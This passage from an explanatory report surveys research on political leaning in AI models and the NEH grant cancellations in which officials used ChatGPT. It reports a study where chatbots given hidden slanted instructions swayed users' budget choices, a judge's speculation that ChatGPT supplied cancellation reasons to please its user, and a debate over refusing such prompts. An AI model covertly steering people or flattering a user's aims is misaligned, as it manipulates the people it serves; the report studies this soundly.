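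However, systematic variation made up only 12% of the total. The rest was variation between passages by the same model on the same topic in the same language, and it hardly shrank when the researchers removed the randomness from text generation. Small differences between prompts seem to cause much of it. A single summary or briefing is therefore poor evidence of how a model usually treats a topic. Each language also had only one translation of the prompts, so some of the apparent effect of Thai or Greek may come from a translator's choice of words.

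### Why the results disagree

Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test and came out as the most left-slanted major model in Hall's survey. Both results can be right because Anthropic told the model which side to argue, while the survey questions left the choice open. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty and still recommend abolition when someone asks what the country should do. OpenAI's test covers another situation, in which the user's question is slanted and the model should resist that slant.

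Even the two studies that share a rubric differ, as the scores for models from the same developers show:

| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test | Even-handedness in Amayuelas and colleagues | Hedging gap in Amayuelas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 99.6% (Gemini 3 Flash) | +0.11 |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 89.9% (Grok 4 Fast) | +0.38 |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 81.2% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | +0.37 |
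| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 83.7% (GPT-5.4 mini) | +0.36 |

The multilingual study used mostly smaller models, different topics and 15 languages besides English, and any of these could lower a score. The choice of grader could by itself account for much of the gap. On a subset of 2,419 pairs, Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers checked 12 of the disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini in 11. Typically, the tested model had written text for both sides but had rebutted the opposing arguments or answered a different question, and GPT-5.4 mini counted that as help.

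Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes the same fault in GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair of answers even when one did not engage with the request. A score in the high nineties may mean that the model treats both sides alike or that the grader is lenient, so readers need to know which grader produced each score before they compare two of them.

### Grading the graders

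Hall objects that developers use their own models to judge their own models, which he compares to students grading their own exams. A model may fail to detect a leaning it shares, and his team found that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, a developer with a stake in such ratings, but that does not affect the argument.

Anthropic replies that the choice of grader made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two models with the same leaning would also agree, so this shows only that the graders are consistent. Amayuelas and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing each grader's marks for its own answers with the marks other graders gave them. Cohere's Command A rated itself 12.9 percentage points too high, while the Gemini and GPT graders were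 within half a point. Self-grading can therefore be harmless, but a developer has to demonstrate this for each grader. These results don't show whether the graders match human judgement, because no people independently graded the multilingual pairs.

Model graders may also score balanced answers as leaning to one side. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three models grade role-play answers on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). To check the graders, they submitted three test answers. The clearly left-wing answer averaged +50.1, the clearly right-wing answer −62.3 and the balanced answer +15.5. The three graders gave the balanced answer nearly the same score. Khetan and Khetan conclude that current model graders do not place neutrality at the exact centre of the scale.

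The scoring formula is another possible explanation. Graders mark each answer from 0 to 20 on ten traits. The formula subtracts 10 from each mark, multiplies the result by the trait's weight and adds up the products. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" as right-wing, with a weight of −1. Suppose a balanced answer gets 18 for pragmatism, 4 for certainty and a neutral 10 for everything else. Its score is 8 × 0.875 + (−6) × (−1) = 13. The formula places this answer left of centre because it is careful, even if the grader has no political leaning.

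Whatever its cause, the offset affects how to interpret the benchmark's main result. Seven of the eight models scored roughly between 20 and 40. If the centre is set at the balanced answer's score instead of zero, the lowest-scoring of them barely lean, although one balanced answer is weak evidence for moving the centre. Paired prompts avoid part of this problem, because a constant offset affects both answers equally. However, a grader could still treat caveats as bias in one side's essay and as accuracy in the other's.

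### When the model returns only a number

These tests are directly relevant when a model summarises proposals for human reviewers, as at ARPA-H, because a model that hedges one side's arguments more in essays could well do the same in summaries. Uneven refusals matter for any deployer, since a tool that declines to process some applications on political grounds has in effect made a decision about them.

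The evidence is much weaker for a model that returns only a score or a yes-or-no answer. Even-handedness tests reward a model for being willing to argue for whichever side the user names, but a grant-scoring tool never gets that instruction. It has to judge merit itself, which is closer to answering the open questions on which Americans saw a slant. A model could score 99% with Anthropic's grader and still give lower marks to proposals from one side, and none of these studies tested for that.

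A funder like CRANE could adapt the method. It could write two versions of a proposal with the same team, methods and budget, one to study the benefits of making software companies liable for insecure products and the other to study the harms. The model would score both versions many times, and the funder would repeat this with other pairs. The difference between the two versions' scores is the result, so no grader is needed. Writing the pairs is the hard part, because reviewers from both sides would have to agree beforehand that the two versions deserve the same score. On questions where the evidence favours one side, they may have good reason to disagree.

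## Whether leaning changes rulings, budgets and content moderation

A model's questionnaire answers and essays may not show whether its decisions lean politically. To find out, researchers have to give models a decision to make and check whether politics changes the result. They have tried this with hate speech, criminal trials, public budgets and job applications, mostly in invented cases.

The experiments differ in the source of the model's political stance. An **assigned ideology** is one that a prompt tells the model to adopt, for example by describing the model as a conservative juror. A **default leaning** is the tilt that a model shows without such an instruction. Researchers often assign ideologies because this lets them change the politics and keep everything else the same, but a funder or a court would normally use a model with its default settings. If a model told to be conservative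 gives harsher verdicts, politics can affect its decisions, but its default leaning might be too weak to affect them.

### How many decisions a small shift can change

Whether an effect is small enough to ignore depends on where the deployer sets the pass mark. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals from the political side that a model's leaning disfavours. Without the leaning, their scores would follow a bell curve with the pass mark at the median, so 5,000 would pass. The leaning lowers every score by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average).

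A proposal now fails if its original score was less than 0.2 standard deviations above the pass mark. The share of proposals below that point is Φ(0.2), or 0.5793, so 5,793 of the 10,000 fail instead of 5,000. The leaning has changed 793 decisions. All 793 were close to the pass mark, so no single rejection would look unreasonable.

If the funder accepts only the top 10%, about 692 of the 1,000 proposals that should pass do so. Fewer decisions change than when the pass mark is at the median, but 31% of the rightful winners lose their grants, compared with 16% at the median. A small leaning therefore takes grants from a larger share of rightful winners in competitive schemes than in generous ones.

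The effect is smaller if the funder has a fixed number of grants, because the pass mark then falls with the scores. With 5,000 proposals from each side and 5,000 grants, the same shift moves about 199 grants from one side to the other. The shift is also hard to detect. In a simple comparison of unrelated proposals, a tester would need about 400 from each side to have an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

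### Hate speech and misinformation

The best-known early experiment is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They trained copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on additional left-leaning or right-leaning text, then trained each copy to detect hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning copies were better at detecting hate speech against minorities such as Black and LGBTQ people, and the right-leaning copies were better at detecting it against white people and men. Each side's copies were also stricter about misinformation from the other side's media. Political leaning picked up from training text can therefore affect a model's decisions, at least in a small model that needs separate training for each task.

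Debevc and colleagues instead assigned ideologies to eight open models. They gave the models 13,320 posts about ten groups and asked whether each post was hate speech against the group. Half the posts were hateful. The models answered without a persona, as a centrist, or as a persona from one of the four corners of the Political Compass. Each answer was a probability.

The choice of persona and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13, or 13 percentage points, in the average probability of hate speech, and the effect was smaller for most models. Debevc and colleagues call this modest compared with the personas' effect on Compass scores, and the models' uncertainty about individual posts was larger. But if a platform deletes every post above a fixed probability, a change of 13 percentage points could affect many posts.

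The averages combine all ten groups, so they could also hide the pattern that Feng and colleagues found. If a left-wing persona raised the probability for posts about Muslims and lowered it for posts about Christians, the average would barely change. In a later version, Debevc and colleagues plan to compare the models' Compass positions with their accuracy for each group.

They do report results by group for models without a persona, which are better evidence of default behaviour. The largest Gemma model flagged 96% of the hateful posts against LGBTQ people but only 60% of those against Christians. Its error rates imply that it also flagged about two thirds of the harmless posts about LGBTQ people and a quarter of those about Christians. It distinguished hateful posts from harmless ones about equally well for both groups, but it was much more likely to flag posts about LGBTQ people.

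The results for other groups don't fit the progressive leaning that this suggests. The same model caught 69% of the hateful posts against Muslims, the same share as for white people, and only 59% of those against women. A platform that wanted equal treatment would need to check each group separately, because a left-right score would not predict these gaps.

In a second task, the models had to say whether a debate topic was positive or negative toward its subject. Left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian personas all lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist persona lowered it by about 3. The test had only 30 topics, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a deployer who assigns a model a political role may get more mistakes as well as a different slant.

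### Judges and jurors

In court, a decision-maker is supposed to apply the law whatever their own views. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A lower court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The question on appeal was whether he was guilty even if he had not specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

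GPT-4o decided each of four versions of the case 25 times. The versions varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction or the appeal, and whether the defendant was a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's attitude after the war had no legal bearing on the question.

When the earlier ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction all 25 times, compared with about 40% of the judges. Overall, the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the earlier ruling had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o was 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction when the earlier ruling supported the appeal, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had no significant effect.

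Like GPT-4o, law students in the same experiment followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than professional judges, since few people think students are better judges. They add that a judge's willingness to depart from a rule can prevent bad outcomes. Someone who wants models to meet the standards for officials could conclude the opposite, because those standards require a judge to ignore irrelevant facts about the defendant.

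Other models were less consistent. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with several, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. In eight set-ups the model could read the full documents, whereas GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest ones. The model favoured the sympathetic defendant in three of the eight and the unsympathetic one in one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the cues about sympathy. But they also report that those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full, so differences between the models seem a likelier explanation.

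This experiment suggests that a clear rule leaves less room for political leaning, though it does not test leaning directly, since neither precedent nor sympathy is a political factor. Posner and Saran also told GPT-4o to apply each of five judicial philosophies to the sympathetic defendant's case. It upheld the conviction every time and changed only its reasoning. But this was one case with a precedent directly on point, whereas models' placement among Supreme Court justices comes from disputes in which the law often leaves more room for judgement.

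Jurors have more freedom than judges, and the verdicts of simulated jurors clearly change with the ideology they are assigned. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each juror had a personal profile and a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). An expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crimes. Conservative jurors gave the harshest verdicts, followed by neutral and then liberal ones. Wu notes that studies of real jurors have found a similar difference.

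In most models, a defendant's courtroom statement reduced the severity of the verdict more when the defendant's background better matched the juror's politics. Each defendant had a score, on the same −5 to +5 scale as the jurors, for whether their background would appeal more to conservatives or liberals. Wu measured the match by multiplying the two scores. For example, a defendant at +4 and a liberal juror at +3 have a match of +12, while the same defendant and a conservative juror at −3 have a match of −12.

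However, the profiles included more than an ideology. One describes a law firm assistant who attended Black Lives Matter protests and is likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that follows this profile will be lenient because the prompt calls for it. Wu also chose debatable cases, which gave politics more room to affect the verdict than in an ordinary trial. Every juror and model agreed on the verdict in only three of the 500 cases.

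Every juror in the experiment has a profile, so the results cannot show how severe the models would be by default. The main lesson for a court is that a clerk could unintentionally change the outcome by describing in the prompt the kind of judge the model should imitate.

### Dividing a social budget

Budgets are a good test of a model's default behaviour because the model has to choose priorities even if nobody assigns it an ideology. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. The prompt described each model as a public policy expert and included the total budget, the country's main problems and a list of 72 spending lines in 12 areas. Each model answered six times for each country.

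All four models gave pensions a far smaller share than governments do. The average was 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany, compared with 40% to 45% in real European social budgets. The models gave housing about 8.7% instead of 2%, and employment about 11.2% instead of 5.5%. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that this is not simply a left-wing tilt, since one might expect a left-leaning model to protect pensions. They suggest that housing and youth unemployment dominate public debate, and therefore the models' training text, even though governments spend far more on pensions.

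A simpler explanation is the prompt, which mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment of about 28% in Spain. The models may have responded to this. The list of spending lines may have mattered even more. Pensions had five of the 72 lines and housing had seven, so an even split across the lines would give pensions 6.9% and housing 9.7%. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%. The list also included education, justice and the environment, which are missing from the real shares used for comparison, and any money for those areas left less for pensions.

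All four models received the same text, so neither the prompt nor the list explains why they disagreed. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a difference of about $69 billion on a budget of $390 billion. Claude's six answers were all between 24% and 26%, so the gap was not random variation. DeepSeek was much less consistent on health, giving it between 7% and 24% of the Spanish budget.

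The models' national origins did not explain the differences either. Claude's allocations were closest to those of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with a correlation of 0.99 in Spain and 0.97 in Germany. The models differed most in whether they concentrated the money on a few areas or spread it widely.

How much to spend on pensioners is a contested political question, so each of these budgets reflects a political stance. Overall, the stances do not lean left or right, so a limit that targeted only left-right tilt would miss them. A finance ministry that used one model for a first draft would get that model's priorities too, and might not notice them unless it compared the draft with another model's.

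### Political cues about an applicant

A model's leaning could also affect how it treats people who reveal their politics. A **swap test** checks this directly by running the same case twice with only one personal attribute changed. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 334 real résumés from computing, teaching and construction. They added a sentence saying the applicant was proud to volunteer for either the Democratic or the Republican Party. They then asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and an early version of Claude whether each résumé suited the job category.

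The main measure was the share of suitable résumés that a model accepted. Claude accepted more from Democrats than from Republicans. GPT-3.5 also favoured Democrats, by 30% for teaching jobs but not significantly for the other two job categories. Bard showed no significant difference. A later paper, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), describes the political effect as limited. That is fair for Bard, but a 30% gap would matter a great deal to Republicans applying for teaching jobs.

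NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023) gives an example of the reasons a model can produce for such a rejection. The researchers tested Alpaca, a small open model, with a technique that brings out how a model's answers to two inputs differ. One explanation it produced was that Republican Party membership might be a conflict of interest for some employers. The technique produced such reasons only some of the time, so they may not be typical.

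When Veldanda and colleagues had each model summarise the résumés and then judge its own summaries, they found no significant difference between the parties. The removal of the political sentence cannot fully explain this, because Claude's summaries still mentioned the party in 18% to 38% of cases, and the researchers found little bias even in summaries that kept such details. They suggest that a shorter text helps a model focus on the relevant facts. An employer could try this cheaply, but would have to check that the summaries did not leave out qualifications.

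This is weak evidence about current models. All three models are long out of date, and Claude's overall accuracy was only 68%. Few applicants would write such a blunt sentence, and they are more likely to mention a union, a church or a campaign group. The direction of the bias may also have changed, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5's racial bias had disappeared or reversed in later models.

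Other studies give only indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues found that adding a right-wing party's name to a motion lowered models' support for it, but they tested judgments of motions rather than of people. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), minority job applicants received significantly higher scores only if they came from states that had voted Democratic. The study covered five states and was not designed to test politics, and the paper describes this result as suggestive. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), an experiment on immigration, reports that most countries of origin had no significant effect on which applicants the models chose, but a model can be neutral about nationality and still favour one side's immigration policy.

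A deployer can test its own model now, without waiting for better studies. A funder like CRANE could make two versions of each past proposal, one mentioning the applicant's work for a conservative campaign group and the other for a progressive one, and compare the scores. Unlike the paired proposals on software liability, the two versions would differ only in a detail that should not affect the score, so reviewers would not have to agree on whether two different projects had equal merit.

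### When a person makes the final decision

Many organisations promise that a person will make the final decision, but this removes the problem only if that person can resist the model's slant. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can, using 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

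Participants first chose their own budget. They then sent it to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it in at least three messages and submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers did not tell participants that it might be slanted.

Each biased version of the chatbot moved people toward its side, including people from the opposing party. The table shows the change in the average share of the budget, in percentage points, when participants talked to a chatbot biased toward the other side.

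| Spending area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Four of these eight changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group: both changes on education, the Democrats' change on veterans and the Republicans' change on public safety. Both changes on welfare narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the other two were further from it.

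The biased chatbots used similar methods of persuasion to the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as the safety of citizens in one case and a fairer society in the other. Such a slant is hard to catch in a briefing because every sentence may be accurate.

About 54% of the participants with a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they moved about as much as those who did not. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because the groups were small and people who noticed the bias may have differed in other ways. People who said they knew more about AI than average were slightly less affected on some questions. A warning label or a short training course may therefore help less than deployers hope.

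Fisher and colleagues deliberately gave the liberal and conservative versions strong ideologies. Those versions took a stance on nearly every Political Compass statement, while the neutral version declined to do so on 76% of them. The ordinary leaning of a commercial model would probably move people less. But in a second task, in which participants learned about obscure policies, the neutral version also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on two policies that liberals usually support. The information itself may have persuaded them, but the study could not test this because it had no group that learned about the policies without a chatbot.

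Real officials may be harder to sway than online volunteers making decisions for an imaginary city, because they know their field, answer for their decisions and often work in panels. But they are also busy and may see hundreds of model recommendations a week. Expertise does not fully protect them either. Glazko and colleagues cite research in which experienced recruiters who were sceptical of AI still tended to accept a system's advice when its recommendations were inconsistent.

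Human review can catch clear mistakes, but it does not reliably remove a leaning. One common safeguard is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the model's. Participants in the budget experiment did this, and the chatbot still influenced them. The safeguard is more useful for measuring that influence. A funder that records each reviewer's score before and after the model's advice can see how far the advice moves scores and whether it moves them more often toward one political side.

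## When the user supplies the political test: ChatGPT and the US humanities grants

In the budget experiment, researchers hid a political instruction in a chatbot and studied its effect on people. In March 2025, US officials asked ChatGPT an openly political question and used its answers to help cancel more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature, had already awarded the grants. The fullest account is in Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which ended the first round of the resulting lawsuits.

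### How the officials chose the grants

Congress created NEH in 1965 and gave its chairperson the power to award grants, with advice from a council of private citizens. In practice, outside experts and staff review each application first. Congress also told the agency to support work that reflects the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at NEH, could recall only a couple of grants being cancelled, each because the recipient had broken the terms.

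On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff then rated the connection of each grant awarded under President Biden to DEI and related topics as high, medium, low or "not applicable". On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

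Fox next used ChatGPT to search the grants that staff had marked "not applicable" for links to DEI that would justify cancelling more of them. He submitted short descriptions from the agency's spreadsheet with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

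Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into his spreadsheets and combined them with the staff ratings to produce the final lists. Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, received the lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. He objected to cancelling projects that had no DEI component, but conceded to Fox in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald had noticed some of the errors that human review is meant to catch, but he had no power to correct them.

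### How the wording shaped the answers

*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants, about 91%. The $349,000 grant was for a new heating, ventilation and cooling system at the High Point Museum in North Carolina. ChatGPT's reason was that better conditions for the collections fitted the goal of "greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already started the work and later recovered about 70% of the award. ChatGPT also flagged grants for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, recordings of Boston Pops concerts and an edition of ancient Roman laws.

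The prompt made such answers likely. The words "at all" meant that any connection counted, however slight, and the yes-or-no format had no equivalent of the staff's "low" rating. ChatGPT also had to answer before explaining, so unless it reasoned beforehand, it chose "Yes" or "No" and then wrote a reason to fit. The 120-character limit allows about 20 words, which is too few to weigh evidence on both sides. ChatGPT exceeded that limit in its answer about the museum, which is about 155 characters long.

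Without a definition of DEI, ChatGPT had to use its own interpretation, and the results were inconsistent. Rogelberg counted 11 grants for heating and cooling equipment, and ChatGPT flagged two of them. It also flagged a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but not a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. McMahon treats the veterans' grants as evidence of racial discrimination. The comparison resembles a swap test, but the two projects differed in more than the veterans' ancestry.

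McMahon also speculates that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. But ChatGPT answered no for nine of the 11 heating and cooling grants, so it did not agree every time, and the loose wording alone could explain many of the strange answers.

### The ruling of 7 May 2026

Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued. McMahon ruled for them, first because DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress had given NEH's chairperson power over the agency's grants, and even Trump's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had been kept and others cancelled. McMahon concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions.

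She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government can choose what it says itself, but NEH pays scholars to express their own views, and it requires recipients to state that those views are not necessarily the agency's. When the government funds private speech in this way, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes the ideas. McMahon called the cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She found that officials committed a further violation by targeting grants because of their association with the Biden administration.

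McMahon's reasoning depends less on the wording of Fox's prompt than on why the officials acted. This matters because one could object that the prompt asked about a topic and not a viewpoint, since a book attacking DEI programmes also relates to DEI and ChatGPT should have flagged it too. The officials cancelled grants for the ideas they believed the projects expressed, and it did not matter to McMahon whether they were right about a particular project. DOGE's public statement supports her reading, since it promised that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

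The third violation concerned equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. Fox's keywords included terms for racial and sexual minorities, and ChatGPT often gave little more than the group a project was about as its reason for flagging it. It flagged a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed and explained that the film was "focused on a singular race". The government can classify by race only if it shows a compelling reason and uses means closely fitted to that reason. McMahon found that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, because the group a project studies doesn't show whether the project has merit or wastes money.

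Government lawyers argued that any classification by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and left the grant in place. She held that when officials act on an AI tool's classifications, those classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes. This reasoning would apply whether or not the model had a political leaning.

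McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from reallocating the money on the basis of the cancellations. She did not order immediate payment, and the government may still end individual grants on lawful grounds.

### The government's defence and the appeal

The government's best argument is that voters chose a president who opposed DEI, and his officials carried out his orders to stop paying for it. Its lawyers added that the officials were promoting merit and reducing waste, and that the government does not have to subsidise every kind of speech. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to deny a tax subsidy for lobbying and to withhold family-planning money from programmes that offer abortion. The government did not dispute that it had ended grants because of their perceived connection to DEI.

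McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants within the law. But Congress had set the restrictions in the Supreme Court cases, whereas here it had asked NEH to support many of the subjects that DOGE treated as disqualifying. She also found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of projects before cancelling them. Rogelberg reports that Cavanaugh testified that the cuts had not reduced the federal deficit.

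The government appealed to the federal appeals court in New York on 6 July 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The appeal was still pending in late August. The appeals court could overturn the ruling without addressing ChatGPT, because the government also argues that the case is a contract dispute that belongs in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court accepted versions of that argument in other disputes over cancelled grants. McMahon held that those orders do not cover constitutional claims, which the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear.

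Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the ruling could help grant recipients challenge other cancellations in which agencies used AI. But other courts do not have to follow the ruling, because it comes from a single trial judge.

### Why a model without a leaning could have done the same

The political stance in these decisions, that projects related to DEI should lose public money, came from Trump's orders and from Fox and Cavanaugh's reading of them. Fox never asked ChatGPT whether a grant deserved funding. A model with no measurable political leaning could have truthfully answered that a film about Black civil rights relates in some way to DEI, and the officials would still have cancelled the grant.

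Most tests place OpenAI's models left of centre, yet ChatGPT helped carry out a right-wing policy, so a test of its political leaning would not have predicted the result. The same prompt could have served the opposite policy if the officials had cancelled the grants that received a "No".

ChatGPT's reading of a vague term still helped decide what happened to projects like the museum's. Anyone with the spreadsheet could estimate this effect by giving the same descriptions to several models and counting the disagreements. But of the roughly 1,477 grants DOGE listed for cancellation, McMahon counted only 1,057 that officials had marked as DEI. The other 420 or so lost their funding because the Biden administration had awarded them, so a perfect answer from ChatGPT would not have saved them.

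The case is therefore strong evidence that limiting a model's own stance does not restrict a political criterion set by the deployer. The deployer also set CRANE's diversity criterion, but CRANE published it before anyone applied, and used it alongside six other criteria. DOGE applied its test to grants already awarded, without telling the recipients. Those differences matter to a judge, but a model given only a project description and a question cannot detect them.

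### What might have prevented it

Supporters of limits can reply that a developer could train the model to refuse this kind of request. That would also block people with other purposes, because Fox's prompt did not mention cancelling anything. A historian of public funding might send the same words, as might an NEH employee checking whether minority communities receive the support that Congress asked for. A refusal would hardly have delayed DOGE, since two people spending one minute per description could sort 1,163 grants in about ten hours each, and Fox already had a keyword list.

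A model could target its refusals better if the user revealed the purpose of the request, for example by asking for reasons to cancel grants about Black history. The developer would then be judging whether a government policy was acceptable before any court had ruled on it. Some people would welcome that as a check on officials, while others would see a private company overruling an elected government.

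The model could also ask what the user means by DEI. That would probably have saved the grant for the museum's heating and cooling system, but it would not have saved the grant for the Colfax documentary, because Fox's own understanding of DEI clearly covered it. When a lawyer asked how he had decided what counted as a minority, he said it meant a focus on "any ethnicity, culture, gender". A model that applied this definition perfectly would make fewer absurd mistakes, but the test would be just as political. The main benefit would be that a court could examine a written definition.

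Legal duties on the deployer address the criterion itself, whether officials apply it with a chatbot, a keyword search or their own reading, but enforcing them takes time. McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations in July 2025, nearly four months after the letters went out, and issued her final ruling nine months later. By then, some of the grant periods had ended. Several scholars say they had taken leave from their jobs or given up other work to accept the grants.

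The lawsuit also depended on evidence about ChatGPT that was missing from the documents the government first produced. The details emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which yielded about 3,700 more documents. Using ChatGPT made the officials' test easier to prove, because the spreadsheet recorded the question and a reason for each answer. Officials who had read the descriptions and decided for themselves might have left no such record. If the law required agencies to keep their prompts and the model's answers, and to disclose them when they cancel a grant, recipients could challenge the decision much sooner.

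The constitutional rules in this case also bind only the government. A private foundation could sort its applicants with Fox's prompt without violating the First Amendment, and anyone it rejected would need to challenge the decision under another law, such as a ban on discrimination.

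## Equal treatment or equal outcomes: hiring tests, Colorado's law and the FTC

Laws against discrimination apply to private employers as well as governments, but people disagree about what discrimination is. Suppose a model recommends far fewer applicants from one ethnic group than from another. Some people would call this discrimination unless the employer can justify its criteria. Others would object only if the model treated two equally qualified applicants differently because of their ethnicity. In the United States, this disagreement largely follows party lines. A model that ranks applicants cannot satisfy everyone, so limiting it with a fairness rule means taking a political stance.

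### Two ideas of fairness

**Individual fairness** means treating people alike when the relevant facts about them are the same, whatever their group. **Group fairness** means requiring similar outcomes or error rates across groups.

Individual fairness can be political because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. If an employer counts unbroken employment in an applicant's favour, men and women with the same record get the same score, but parents who took time off to raise children score lower, and most of those parents are women. Group fairness also requires someone to decide which groups to compare and which rates to equalise.

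American law reflects both ideas, through claims of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact occurs when a practice harms one group more than others without a good reason, even if nobody intended the harm.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, now rejects disparate-impact claims. Its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that almost every practice affects some group more than others, so a business can reliably protect itself from such claims only by balancing its decisions by race, which is the discrimination that civil rights law forbids. The FTC adds that unequal results often have innocent causes outside the business.

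Supporters of disparate-impact claims reply that intent is hard to prove. This argument is stronger for language models, because a model has no intent in the legal sense and its developer may not know about the bias. But a swap test can reveal unequal treatment by a model without proof of intent, which is rarely possible with a human manager.

But a swap test cannot detect a criterion that is irrelevant to the job and happens to favour one group. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) cites a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. A test that changed a candidate's gender but not their search history could miss this problem.

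### Why a model cannot meet every standard

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs. In group A, 60 are qualified, and in group B, 40 are. A model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 8 of 40 | 12 of 60 |
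| Total accepted | 56 | 44 |
| Precision (share of those accepted who are qualified) | 48 ÷ 56 = 85.7% | 32 ÷ 44 = 72.7% |

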